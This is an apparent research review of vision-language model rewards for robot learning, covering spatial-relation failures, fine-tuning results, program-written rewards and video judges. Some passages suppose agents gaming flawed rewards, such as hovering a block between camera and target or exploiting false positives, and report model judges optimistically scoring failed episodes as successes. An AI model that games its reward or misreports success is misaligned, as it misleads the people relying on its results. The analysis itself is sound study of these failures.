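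The patch features and the nearly constant caption differences support the explanation that the relation is lost in the score, when the two pooled embeddings are compared. But the text results show that part of the relation is already missing from the caption vector before that step, so a better comparison of the pooled embeddings could not restore that part. The spatial moment avoids the problem by embedding each object's name separately and taking the relation from the split query.

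How well an image embedding works for a spatial reward depends largely on how many objects can move. If a mug moves and the table stays put, the embedding probably contains the mug's position, and a small trained readout might be enough to recover it. If two blocks can both move, researchers cannot yet reliably tell which one is on the left from the whole-image embeddings of CLIP and SigLIP 2. They have been able to tell from the models' patch features in several tests, and also from separate embeddings of the two halves of an image.

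## Whether relational training or larger models remove the failure

The three explanations predict different effects from relational training and larger models. If encoders miss relations because their training never required them, relational training should fix the native score, and a larger encoder trained on ordinary captions should be no better at telling left from right than a small one. If one vector compared by cosine cannot represent relations, neither remedy will work. If the encoder represents the relation but the score doesn't reflect it, relational training should help only to the extent that it aligns the caption vectors with the direction that encodes the relation in the image vectors. Larger encoders might then have better patch features but the same poor native score.

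Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained the kneeling humanoid, were more hopeful. They listed limited spatial reasoning among the weaknesses of existing models and expected larger, more capable models to overcome most of them.

### Captions that always state a relation

The simplest remedy is to put relations into the captions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on the same 373,528 annotated images, varying only the captions, with three models for each of eight caption sets. Training ran for 78 passes through the images, or about 29 million image-caption pairs per model. In the test, each model chose which of two What's Up photographs matched a caption, one with the small object on the left of the furniture and one with it on the right.

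| Captions that state a true relation | Left/right accuracy | Cosine between "left" and "right" captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.3% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 49.4% | 0.794 |
| 5% | 50.8% | 0.973 |
| 10% | 51.0% | 0.956 |
| 25% | 50.2% | 0.983 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 0.984 |
| 100% | 49.7% | 0.987 |
| About half (every caption states a relation, chosen at random) | 51.0% | 0.948 |

The 24 models averaged 50.04%, with no trend. The bottom row is a control in which the relation word is unrelated to the picture. The control models scored slightly higher than the models whose captions were all true, so the truth of the captions evidently made no difference to the score. More varied wording, such as "A is west of B" or "scanning left to right, the A then the B", changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

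The image encoders did learn a little from relational captions. A probe on the image embedding identified which side the small object was on with about 75% accuracy when all training captions stated a relation, compared with 66% to 73% when none did. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that relational captions improve the spatial information in the image embedding but don't align it with the captions. Because they had only three models per caption set, they claim the direction of this effect but not its size.

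These results count against the idea that captions mention relations too rarely. They are a weaker test of the idea that training batches rarely include competing captions that differ only in the relation, because for most images a random batch of 1,024 pairs probably contained no caption with the same two objects the other way round.

### Why "left" and "right" captions stay together

"Left" and "right" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary use. *What's left can't be right*, by Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, points out that "A horse is standing to the left of a tree" shares 90% of its words with the "right" version, and that the matching pictures can be mirror images. Annotators sometimes mean the horse's left and sometimes the viewer's.

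The loss function shows how weak the pressure to separate the two words is. Take the half of the loss that picks an image for a caption, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to image k as the match for caption i. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, a training step moves the caption's vector in the direction

$$t\sum_{k}p_k\,(x_i-x_k)$$

Each wrong image pushes the caption's embedding away from its own, in proportion to the probability the model still gives that image. In a random batch, the wrong images show other things, so these pushes mostly help the model distinguish objects, such as dogs from bicycles. Once the right image has a probability of 99%, the wrong ones share the remaining 1% and the pushes are tiny. If the batch also contains a mirrored copy of image i, called image k, and the model cannot tell which one matches the caption, the copy gets a probability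 of about one half and its push is much larger. The difference $x_i-x_k$ consists entirely of the part of the embedding that changes sign when the image is mirrored, so this push helps the model learn to distinguish left from right in the caption.

But moving the two captions apart helps only if they separate along the direction in which the images differ. In the models trained with 1% relational captions, the cosine similarity between the two captions fell to 0.794, yet accuracy stayed at chance. The relational words may have been so rare that each became tied to the few pictures it appeared with.

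### A mirrored rival for every image

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also built batches of this kind. Each batch paired every image with its mirror image, and their captions differed only in the relation word. An encoder that cannot tell left from right cannot get the loss below log 2, or 0.69, in such batches. A control used the same data but put each image and its mirror image in different batches.

Across three training runs, the encoders trained with rivals in the batch scored 47.1%, 48.5% and 52.9% on What's Up, and those trained without them scored 39.8%, 41.7% and 48.5%. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 70% as success and anything up to 55% as failure, so the result counted as a failure.

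I would not read too much into it, an impatient reader might say, and there are two good reasons for that caution.

The training set had only 65,536 image-caption pairs, and the encoders went through it more than 400 times, so they could have lowered the loss by memorizing which caption went with which image. They also located objects poorly, so they had little chance of learning which object was on the left. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied their spatial moment to these encoders' patch features, it identified 32% to 37% of the four-way pasted arrangements, compared with 81% to 99% for public encoders and 25% for guessing.

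The small encoders that learned left and right from rows of ten pixels had neither problem, and their objects always looked the same. Yamamoto and colleagues found that these encoders learned in stages, first handling single objects in new positions, then familiar pairs of objects in new layouts, and finally pairs they had never seen. Encoders trained on 65,536 photographic pairs may never have progressed far enough through these stages for the rivals to matter.

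### Fine-tuning an encoder that already knows the objects

Starting from a pretrained CLIP avoids this difficulty. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned one in three ways, each using 2,000 steps and 256,000 image-caption pairs. The first used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The second used hard negatives in the style of NegCLIP. The third used simulator images, with left/right swaps in the batch. The original model scored 50.5% on the What's Up photographs, and the fine-tuned models scored 51.5%, 49.5% and 48.5%.

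In the simulator run, training loss fell to 0.013. An encoder that ignored the relation could not have got its loss below 0.69 if every image had its swap in the batch, or below 0.087 if only one image in eight did. So the encoder must have learned to match its training images with the right captions, but this ability did not carry over to photographs. This failure to transfer may matter less for a similarity reward, since an agent trained in a simulator needs a score that works on that simulator's images.

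Hoehing and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They took 867 nouns from the test benchmark, generated ten pictures of each with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and pasted pairs of objects onto generated backgrounds. They paired each composite with one in which the objects had swapped sides, and put both in the same batch. Each batch of 512 images contained 64 composites and 448 COCO photographs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 57% on ARO's "left" captions and from 49% to 56% on its "right" captions.

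The test has 15,482 items, so chance cannot explain the rise. Wording is also an unlikely cause, because Li and colleagues found that other encoders scored close to 50% on a sample of these items when given unrelated images. The rise is still small. The benchmark's ambiguous captions don't account for most of the remaining errors, because a readout of the patch features gets about 90% of the sampled items right.

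Fine-tuning changed the caption vectors far more than it changed the accuracy. The average cosine between a "left" caption and its "right" counterpart fell from 0.989 to 0.595. The cosine between unrelated nouns also fell, from 0.790 to 0.173, so part of the change was a general spreading of the text vectors. The distance between "left" and "right" captions grew from about 22% to about 70% of the distance between two random nouns. But the wrong caption still scored higher more than 40% of the time, which again suggests that the captions mostly separated in directions that don't match the images.

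### What could reconcile the fine-tuning results

Differences in training might matter. Hoehing and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, and their warm-up phase, in which the learning rate gradually rises, was set to 2,000 steps, as long as each of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's entire runs. Hoehing and colleagues also used a learning rate a hundred times higher than Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used in their simulator run. The composites covered hundreds of kinds of object, including those in the test, and object variety helped Yamamoto and colleagues' encoders most. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou say that their simulator run does not reproduce the earlier recipe and that their results don't contradict it.

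The tests differed as well. Hoehing and colleagues gave the encoder one image and two captions, while Mostajabdaveh and Zhou gave it one caption and two photographs. Here are made-up scores for an encoder that has learned a little about left and right:

| | "mug left of table" | "mug right of table" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the mug on the left | 0.262 | 0.258 |
| Photograph with the mug on the right | 0.250 | 0.254 |

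In each row, the encoder picks the right caption for the photograph. In the columns, it picks the upper photograph for both captions, so it is right only once. Something other than the spatial relation, perhaps better lighting, raises the upper photograph's scores by more than the small difference the relation makes. An encoder could therefore score 100% at choosing captions and 50% at choosing photographs.

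Hoehing and colleagues' encoder scored 57% at choosing between captions for one image, but a similarity reward compares different images against one caption, so that figure may overstate how useful the encoder would be as a reward. For the reward to be useful, a change in the spatial relation has to change the score by more than changes in the arm, the shadows and the camera do.

### Encoders tuned for composition

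Several groups have fine-tuned CLIP to pay more attention to how words combine. Li and colleagues tested three of the resulting encoders, NegCLIP, CLoVe and CE-CLIP, on their balanced sets. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy with the right image and the second is the accuracy with an unrelated one:

| Test set | Guessing | NegCLIP | CLoVe | CE-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, left/right | 50% | 50.3 / 49.7 | 48.8 / 50.1 | 51.3 / 50.9 |
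| COCO-spatial | 50% | 44.8 / 49.5 | 51.5 / 51.0 | 52.5 / 50.7 |
| What's Up, two objects on a tabletop | 50% | 48.3 / 51.7 | 48.6 / 47.7 | 50.0 / 49.4 |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning, left/right | 50% | 52.9 / 52.8 | 51.0 / 51.8 | 53.3 / 52.7 |
| What's Up, object and furniture | 25% | 33.3 / 26.2 | 34.6 / 23.8 | 31.1 / 27.5 |

Only the bottom row shows clear gains from the right image. Its four choices include "on" and "under", which change how the objects look, so the encoders may have improved on those two relations without learning left and right. Li and colleagues also list a "direction-targeted recipe" that scored 62.1% on the tabletop photographs, against 47.7% with unrelated images, but 50.4% on ARO's left and right. The tabletop set mixes left/right with front/behind, so the gain could come from depth.

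The same check casts doubt on some of NegCLIP's better-known gains. On ARO's vertical relations, NegCLIP scored 80.1% and CLIP 55.9%. With unrelated images, NegCLIP still scored 69.9%, compared with CLIP's 47.4%. Most of the 24-point advantage therefore remained when the picture was wrong, which suggests that training on swapped captions taught NegCLIP which captions sound plausible. It did learn something about the images too: the right image gained it 10.3 points, slightly more than CLIP's 8.5, even though NegCLIP had less room to improve. (The comparison isn't perfect, since this CLIP uses smaller patches than the one NegCLIP started from.)

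### Larger models and the kneeling humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues based their forecast on a comparison of four CLIP models as rewards for kneeling, running each with two random seeds. The humanoid never succeeded with the three smaller models but succeeded in 100% of the rated episodes with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. The smallest model also came from a different developer and had different training data, so the models differed in more than size.

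Behind the jump from 0% to 100% was a gradual improvement. The researchers had people label images as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how far each model's reward was from those labels. For a goal of this kind, their measure, called EPIC distance, reduces to

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. A correlation of 0.28 gives a distance of 0.6, and a correlation of 0.68 gives 0.4. The distance shrank steadily as the models grew.

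A steady improvement in the reward model can produce a sudden success in the agent because the agent seeks the highest score. Suppose a small model gives crouching 0.27 and kneeling 0.26. The agent learns to crouch and never kneels. If a slightly better model reverses the order, the same training algorithm can produce an agent that kneels every time. Rocamonde and colleagues don't establish that this happened, but it would explain why they found the point of success hard to predict.

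Accuracy on left and right shows no such improvement. Hoehing and colleagues compared four models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, while accuracy on left and right went from 50.5% to 50.0%. Li and colleagues found 49.95% accuracy on left and right for SigLIP 2 so400m, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the CLIP model they tested.

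The different sizes of SigLIP 2 make the contrast clearer. These are Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's results for left/right image search, with and without the spatial moments computed from the patch features:

| SigLIP 2 model | Native score, one wrong image | With moments, one wrong image | Native score, first among 21 | With moments, first among 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2% | 93.8% | 5.1% | 67.5% |
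| Large | 52.5% | 95.2% | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| so400m | 52.7% | 96.2% | 5.6% | 75.3% |

The larger models' patch features locate objects better, but their native scores hardly change. Some of the improvement may come from resolution, because the largest model divides an image into 729 patches and the base model into 196. Even for "on" and "under", where native scores can be above chance, a larger model does not always score higher. The so400m model scored 57.8% on photographs of these two relations, and the much smaller original CLIP scored 60.7%.

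Newer pretraining has not solved the problem either. TIPS-v2, a family of encoders from Google, adds training meant to improve spatial awareness in the patch features. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested two versions on left and right using the encoders' native score, and got 48.1% and 47.6%.

Both findings about size make sense if a larger model gets better at what its training rewards. Recognizing a kneeling body helps match captions with pictures, because people write "kneeling" in captions and the pose looks distinctive. More parameters and data help the encoder recognize more visual patterns like this and tell similar ones apart, but they do not make training reward it for connecting the word "left" with one side of the picture.

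The forecast by Rocamonde and colleagues was about vision-language models in general, so it may still come true for other kinds of model. Generative models already do much better. When Li and colleagues directly asked Qwen3.6, a generative model with 27 billion parameters, it chose the right caption for 89.7% of the same ARO items.

Whether larger encoders detect closeness better is an open question. Two touching blocks look slightly different from two blocks with a gap between them, so a larger encoder might learn to distinguish them, as one did with kneeling. One test would be to use CLIP models of several sizes to score the 2022 series of a blue object approaching a yellow one, and check whether the dip at the goal gets smaller as the models get larger.

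## Which reward designs capture arrangement

Researchers have made some rewards respond to where objects are by retraining the encoder, calculating positions, or replacing the encoder with a generative model. Each change tests a different idea about why the plain similarity reward fails.

### Captions written from object positions

Mahmoudieh and colleagues repaired their reward in the same paper that showed it dipping at the goal. CLIP could find the objects, so they used it only for that and worked out the relations from coordinates. The procedure has five steps:

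1. A simulated arm moves at random while a program saves images of the objects in many positions.
2. The researchers use a method called Grad-CAM to compute a heat map of CLIP's response to each object's name, such as "red block", and take the hottest point as the object's position.
3. Fixed rules turn the positions into captions about the relation between the objects.
4. A copy of CLIP trains on these images and captions with the usual contrastive loss.
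5. During reinforcement learning, the retrained encoder scores the camera image against the goal sentence and against sentences about wrong arrangements. The agent receives 1 if the goal sentence scores highest and 0 otherwise.

These are some of the rules in step 3:

| Caption | Rule | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| left of | object 1 has the smaller horizontal coordinate | front |
| on top of | horizontal positions nearly match, and object 1 is slightly higher | front |
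| in front of | object 1 is further forward | side |
| close to | distance is below a threshold | front, tilted 45° downward |
| inside of | distance is below a much smaller threshold | front, tilted 45° downward |

The tilted camera matters for closeness because a level front camera shows a gap from left to right but not a gap in depth.

Agents trained on this reward learned the pushing, stacking and placing tasks where the plain dot product had failed. Averaged over three runs, they did about as well as agents whose reward used the objects' true positions. They also matched agents whose reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of the goal.

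The new reward still compares one vector per image with one vector per caption. A single-vector comparison can therefore support rewards for directed relations and for closeness, at least in a small simulated world, contrary to what Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument would suggest. The result fits the training explanation better. Every caption in the new data states a relation, and the scenes contain only a few kinds of object, so recognizing the objects is rarely enough to match an image with its caption. The agents also trained in the same simulator that supplied the images, so the new reward didn't have to transfer to photographs, as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's simulator-trained encoder failed to do.

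However, the repair changes the captions, the type of image and the way the score becomes a reward all at once. Mahmoudieh and colleagues report that the yes-or-no reward worked better than the retrained encoder's raw dot product. They don't report how the original CLIP does with the same comparison, which could help even without retraining. Suppose the goal sentence scores 0.27 just before the goal and 0.25 at the goal, while a sentence that places the pucks apart scores 0.28 and then 0.22. The raw score falls at the goal, but the comparison gives a reward of 0 before the goal and 1 at the goal. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a change in lighting, doesn't affect the comparison.

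The drawback is that the reward no longer increases as the agent gets closer to the goal, so the agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything. Reaching it by chance was feasible here because the tasks confined the objects to a plane.

A later experiment in the same paper had more modest results. The researchers trained agents on 18 arrangement tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, then trained a single policy to imitate them all from written instructions. In episodes of up to 100 steps, the blocks were in the right arrangement for 29.9 steps on average. With a blue block, which the policy had never seen, the average was 22.4. A policy trained without instructions averaged 14.8 on the same new tasks, since moving blocks around sometimes puts them in the right place by chance.

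### Rewards written as programs

The coordinate rules can also serve directly as the reward, without a retrained encoder. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write such rules. They gave it one image of the starting scene and one of the finished task, and asked for programs that find the relevant objects and check whether the robot has completed each part of the task.

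In one task, a robot arm had to push a green cube to a yellow target. GPT-4 proposed a program that finds both by color and size and computes

$$r=\frac{d_{\text{initial}}-d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{initial}}}$$

where d is the distance between cube and target in the image. If the cube starts 40 pixels away, the reward is 0 at the start, 0.5 at 20 pixels and 1 at the target. It rises with every bit of progress and turns negative if the arm pushes the cube the wrong way.

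GPT-4's first attempts were often wrong, so the researchers tested each program on two recordings of expert behavior and 100 of random behavior. A program for part of a task passed only if it reported completion in both expert recordings and in few of the random ones. The random recordings were meant to catch false positives, which agents learn to exploit. GPT-4 failed eleven times before it wrote a program that passed for finding a blue M-shaped object, and three times for the green cube.

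On the cube-pushing task and a similar one in which the cube had to slide, agents with the program's reward generally succeeded more often than agents rewarded only on success. But the comparison doesn't show how well the program's reward would work alone, because the method adds it to the environment's own reward.

This design needs a model with some spatial understanding only once, to write the program. The program then computes the relation by subtracting object positions. Because it doesn't use CLIP's features, the experiment isn't evidence about what they contain. The whole difficulty moves to finding the objects, and Venuto and colleagues report trouble with shadows, overlapping objects and objects of similar color. Meta-World, the benchmark on which other groups plotted erratic CLIP scores, is a hard case because the robot is almost the same color as the things it handles.

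### A "next to" reward from patch features

An encoder's patch features could replace the color detector, which would let the user name any object the encoder recognizes. As in the displacement readout, each object's center would be an average of the patch positions, with weights that sum to one and favor the patches that best match the object's name:

$$c_A=\sum_i w_i^A\,p_i,\qquad r=-\|c_A-c_B\|$$

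Here $p_i$ is the position of patch i, $w_i^A$ is the weight of object A on that patch, and $c_A$ is A's estimated center. The reward is highest when the two centers coincide. Swapping A and B doesn't change the reward, which is correct for "next to" because the relation is symmetric.

For a small example, take a row of 12 patches with a yellow block on patch 10. A red block moves from patch 5 to patch 9, where it touches the yellow one. Suppose that 80% of each block's weight falls on its own patch and the other 20% spreads evenly over the row, whose middle is at 6.5. The yellow block's estimated center is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 9.3. The table gives the estimated distance between the blocks, so lower numbers mean a higher reward:

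| Red block on patch | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks visible | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gripper hides the yellow block at the goal | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| A second red block lies on patch 12 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the reward rises at every step. The stray weight shrinks all distances by a fifth but keeps their order, so the method tolerates imprecise matching as long as the imprecision stays constant while the block moves.

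Hiding an object breaks that condition. When the yellow block is hidden, its weight spreads over the whole row, so its estimated center jumps to 6.5. A duplicate red block puts the estimated center between the two red blocks, as it does for the spatial moment. In both cases the reward is highest one patch short of the goal, so the agent would stop there, as it would with the dip in CLIP's native score.

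If a hidden object hasn't moved, remembering where it was last seen would fix the problem in the second row. Venuto and colleagues did something similar by asking GPT-4 to store the positions of stationary objects from the first image. For duplicates, one could start with the right object and follow it from frame to frame.

The reward could instead use the single best-matching patch as the object's position, much as the 2022 repair used the hottest point. Li and colleagues tested this in their displacement readout with CLIP. On the tidy tabletop photographs of What's Up, the best patch scored 49.2 points above guessing with an unrelated image, compared with 41.0 for the weighted average. On the more cluttered left/right photographs of ARO, the weighted average scored 41.4 points above that baseline and the best patch 24.1. A robot's table may look more like the tidy photographs, but the best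 patch moves in jumps, so the agent would get no reward for movements smaller than a patch.

Even if the block centers were located perfectly, an agent could exploit this reward because it measures distance in the image rather than on the table. The agent could hold the red block in the air between the camera and the yellow block, where the centers nearly coincide in the image, and earn more reward than for setting the blocks side by side. A second camera would show the gap between the blocks. Capping the reward at the distance where the blocks touch would remove the incentive to bring the centers any closer, but the agent could still earn the capped reward by holding the block in the air.

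Li and colleagues tested their readout on photographs, not as a reward for agents. The 2022 repair, a similar method, did train agents successfully. It used positions from CLIP's feature map to determine the captions for training a new encoder, then used that encoder's output as the reward instead of a distance.

### Filtering the embedding with a picture of the goal

MARVL, the system by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the cosine between pooled embeddings rather than computing positions. It is designed to remove whatever makes that cosine fluctuate.

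The first step makes the image embedding less sensitive to the camera's viewpoint. The researchers rendered 500 images of Meta-World scenes from several viewpoints and trained two copies of CLIP's image encoder on them, one to encode the scene and one to encode the viewpoint. A decoder had to rebuild an image from the scene vector of one picture and the viewpoint vector of another, which works only if the scene vector contains what the viewpoints have in common. A contrastive term kept the scene vector aligned with the text. After training, the researchers discarded the viewpoint encoder.

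The second step splits a task into stages, each with a sentence and a picture of how the scene should look at the end. Write $e_{\text{start}}$ and $e_{\text{goal}}$ for the image embeddings at the start and end of a stage, and d for the difference between them. Any current embedding differs from the start by some amount c along d, plus a remainder ε at right angles to d. MARVL keeps the first part and shrinks the second:

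$$e'=e_{\text{start}}+c\,d+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

With α = 0.9, the remainder shrinks to a tenth of its length. If the remainder reflects shadows and irrelevant arm movements, the filtered embedding follows progress much more closely. MARVL filters the stage's sentence in a similar way, using its difference from the neutral text "robot arm", and then takes the cosine similarity between the two filtered embeddings.

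Finally, MARVL suppresses small positive scores that the agent could collect without making progress. It sets a threshold from the scores in the first 10,000 steps and uses a steep curve to push rewards below the threshold toward 0 and those above it toward 1.

On eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, agents that received this reward on top of the sparse task reward learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with earlier similarity rewards. They matched agents with Meta-World's hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and did better at pushing an object and opening a door. Without the filter or the stages, agents reached the same final success rate but took longer. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed during training.

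These results support the view that the image embedding contains usable information about progress that the native score obscures. They are weaker evidence about relations between objects. Zhou and colleagues report better "spatial grounding", by which they mean that the reward stays stable when the camera moves. Most of their tasks involve one object that the robot presses, pushes or opens, and the researchers leave tasks with several objects to future work.

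For left and right, the filter may not help at all. The paper's analysis shows that the reward rises with progress only if the image direction d lines up well enough with the filtered sentence, and in the encoders that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured, the image and caption directions for left and right were almost perpendicular. Suppose a mug has to move from the left of a table to the right, the sentence scores 0.25 with both the start and the goal image, and those two images have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. If the filter removes the remainder completely, the filtered embedding moves in a straight line between two vectors of length one. At the midpoint its length is only 0.949, and since the cosine divides by length, the score there is 0.25/0.949 = 0.264. The reward would rise until the mug was halfway to its goal in the embedding, then fall back to 0.25 at the goal.

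Comparing the current image with the goal image instead would avoid this problem, and MARVL already does this to decide when a stage is complete. But then the goal image specifies the arrangement, and the sentence hardly matters. MARVL's main experiments used goal images collected by hand. Having a language model write the stages and an image generator draw the goal images worked about as well, although training became less steady.

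### Generative models on the same relations

Generative vision-language models avoid the comparison of two separate vectors altogether. Li and colleagues put the questions from their five balanced test sets to several of them:

| Test set | Guessing | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Qwen3-VL, 8B | Qwen3.6, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, left/right | 50% | 65.7% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| COCO-spatial | 50% | 65.6% | 88.4% | 96.2% |
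| What's Up, object and furniture | 25% | 44.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| What's Up, two objects on a tabletop | 50% | 65.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning, left/right | 50% | 63.7% | 83.8% | 88.0% |

Qwen3.6 could not have reached its scores from the wording alone. With unrelated images, it fell to 49–51% on the four two-way sets and to 33% on the four-way set.

LLaVA-1.5 (2023) passes patch features from a version of CLIP to a language model. It does better than CLIP's native score but, on most of these sets, far worse than the displacement readout does with CLIP's patches. Evidently, a model needs to learn to use the patch features as well as have access to them. Qwen3-VL is far more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 at about the same size, so size can't be the main reason for the difference. The two models differ in both image encoder and training, and this comparison can't separate their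 effects.

Accuracy also depends on how the model's output is converted into a number. Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 74.8% on ARO and from 99.4% to 67.9% on the furniture photographs when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the candidate answers instead of using its reply. This is a drawback for reward design because a probability would provide a graded score, unlike a plain yes or no.

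Speed is the other problem. On one H200 graphics processor, Qwen3.6 took about 0.61 seconds per reply, compared with 0.05 for the displacement readout on SigLIP 2. Over a million steps with one image each, that is about seven days compared with 15 hours. Asking for one judgment per episode is much faster, because a million steps in 70-step episodes need only about 14,000 judgments.

### Judging what a robot has done

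Judging from video whether a robot has finished its task is much harder than judging a photograph of a mug beside a table. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of whole robot episodes. Each model received a video and the instruction, and scored the episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the correct scores for all 2,831 episodes. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, was off by 0.91.

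The researchers also trained their own judges, using a method that addresses the two shortages that hurt CLIP. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so a pipeline of language models created failures by rewriting each video's instruction so that the unchanged video satisfied it only partly or not at all. These rewritten instructions work like hard negatives on the text side. The pipeline also cut successful videos short without changing the instruction, producing examples in which the robot is close to the goal but hasn't reached it, the cases that a reward with a dip gets wrong.

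Both kinds of training example reduced error. The 4-billion-parameter judge was off by 1.45 points when trained without either kind, 1.08 when trained without only the shortened videos, and 0.85 when trained on everything. The 8-billion-parameter judge was off by 0.67 points, the lowest error of all 22 models.

The differences carried over to a real robot arm. The researchers started from a policy that rarely succeeded and improved it by reinforcement learning with different judges, then ran 20 trials per task:

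| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues show three of the Gemini model's mistakes. In the first, the robot missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it 2. In the third, the robot appeared to be holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave it 5.

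The model's descriptions of the videos suggest that its three mistakes have different causes, although the researchers attribute the third to a lack of simple spatial reasoning. The model named the objects and their places correctly each time. For the shut drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle, which the video doesn't clearly show, so it was wrong about contact. For the opened drawer, its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, so it missed the decisive last event. For the monkey, it added the placement that "on the towel" requires, describing the robot setting the toy down. That looks more like filling in the expected ending than confusion about the relation.

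### Contact, time and optimism

A wider test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), supports this division. It uses 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tests how well 13 models classify each attempt as a success or a failure. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

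The averages combine sources with very different scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures and 0.89 on a set in which robots moved items between bins. On an assembly dataset, where success depends on whether small parts have fitted together, no model scored above 0.60. The researchers conclude that models do well when they can see which object moved and score close to chance when the outcome depends on physical contact.

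FailBench doesn't report how many errors concern spatial relations. But together with Qwen3.6's results on photographs, it suggests that "left of" is no longer the main obstacle for good generative models. "Next to" probably falls between the easy and hard cases. A ten-centimeter gap is visible as a difference in position, but the difference between touching and almost touching may cover only a few pixels.

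Navasardyan and colleagues also tested whether small details are easier to judge when they appear larger. Gemini 3 Flash first looked at four frames and marked the region on which the outcome would depend, then judged the video cropped to that region. Its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct ones wrong, and it helped most when the outcome depended on a small object in a wide scene.

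The models also tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear, according to an analysis of one model's written reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with more of it. One source contains only failures, and the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward judge labeled all 30 of them successes. This judge averaged 0.62 across all sources, below most of the general-purpose models, despite leading on its own benchmark. Two other models built to detect failures had the opposite bias, answering "failure" almost regardless of the video.

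A bias toward judging attempts successful is especially harmful early in training, when most attempts fail. The policy for the toy monkey succeeded in 5% of attempts. At that rate, a judge that correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures would reward about 39 of the 50 successes and about 219 of the 950 failures in 1,000 attempts, so only 15% of its rewards would go to real successes. A judge that correctly labels 90% of successes but only 64% of failures has the same balanced accuracy, 0.77, but only 12% of its rewards would go to real successes.

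An agent can still learn from such a judge if the errors are random, because success earns a reward more often than failure. Repeatable errors are worse, because if holding the monkey above the towel reliably scores 5 out of 5, the reward gives the agent no incentive to let go.
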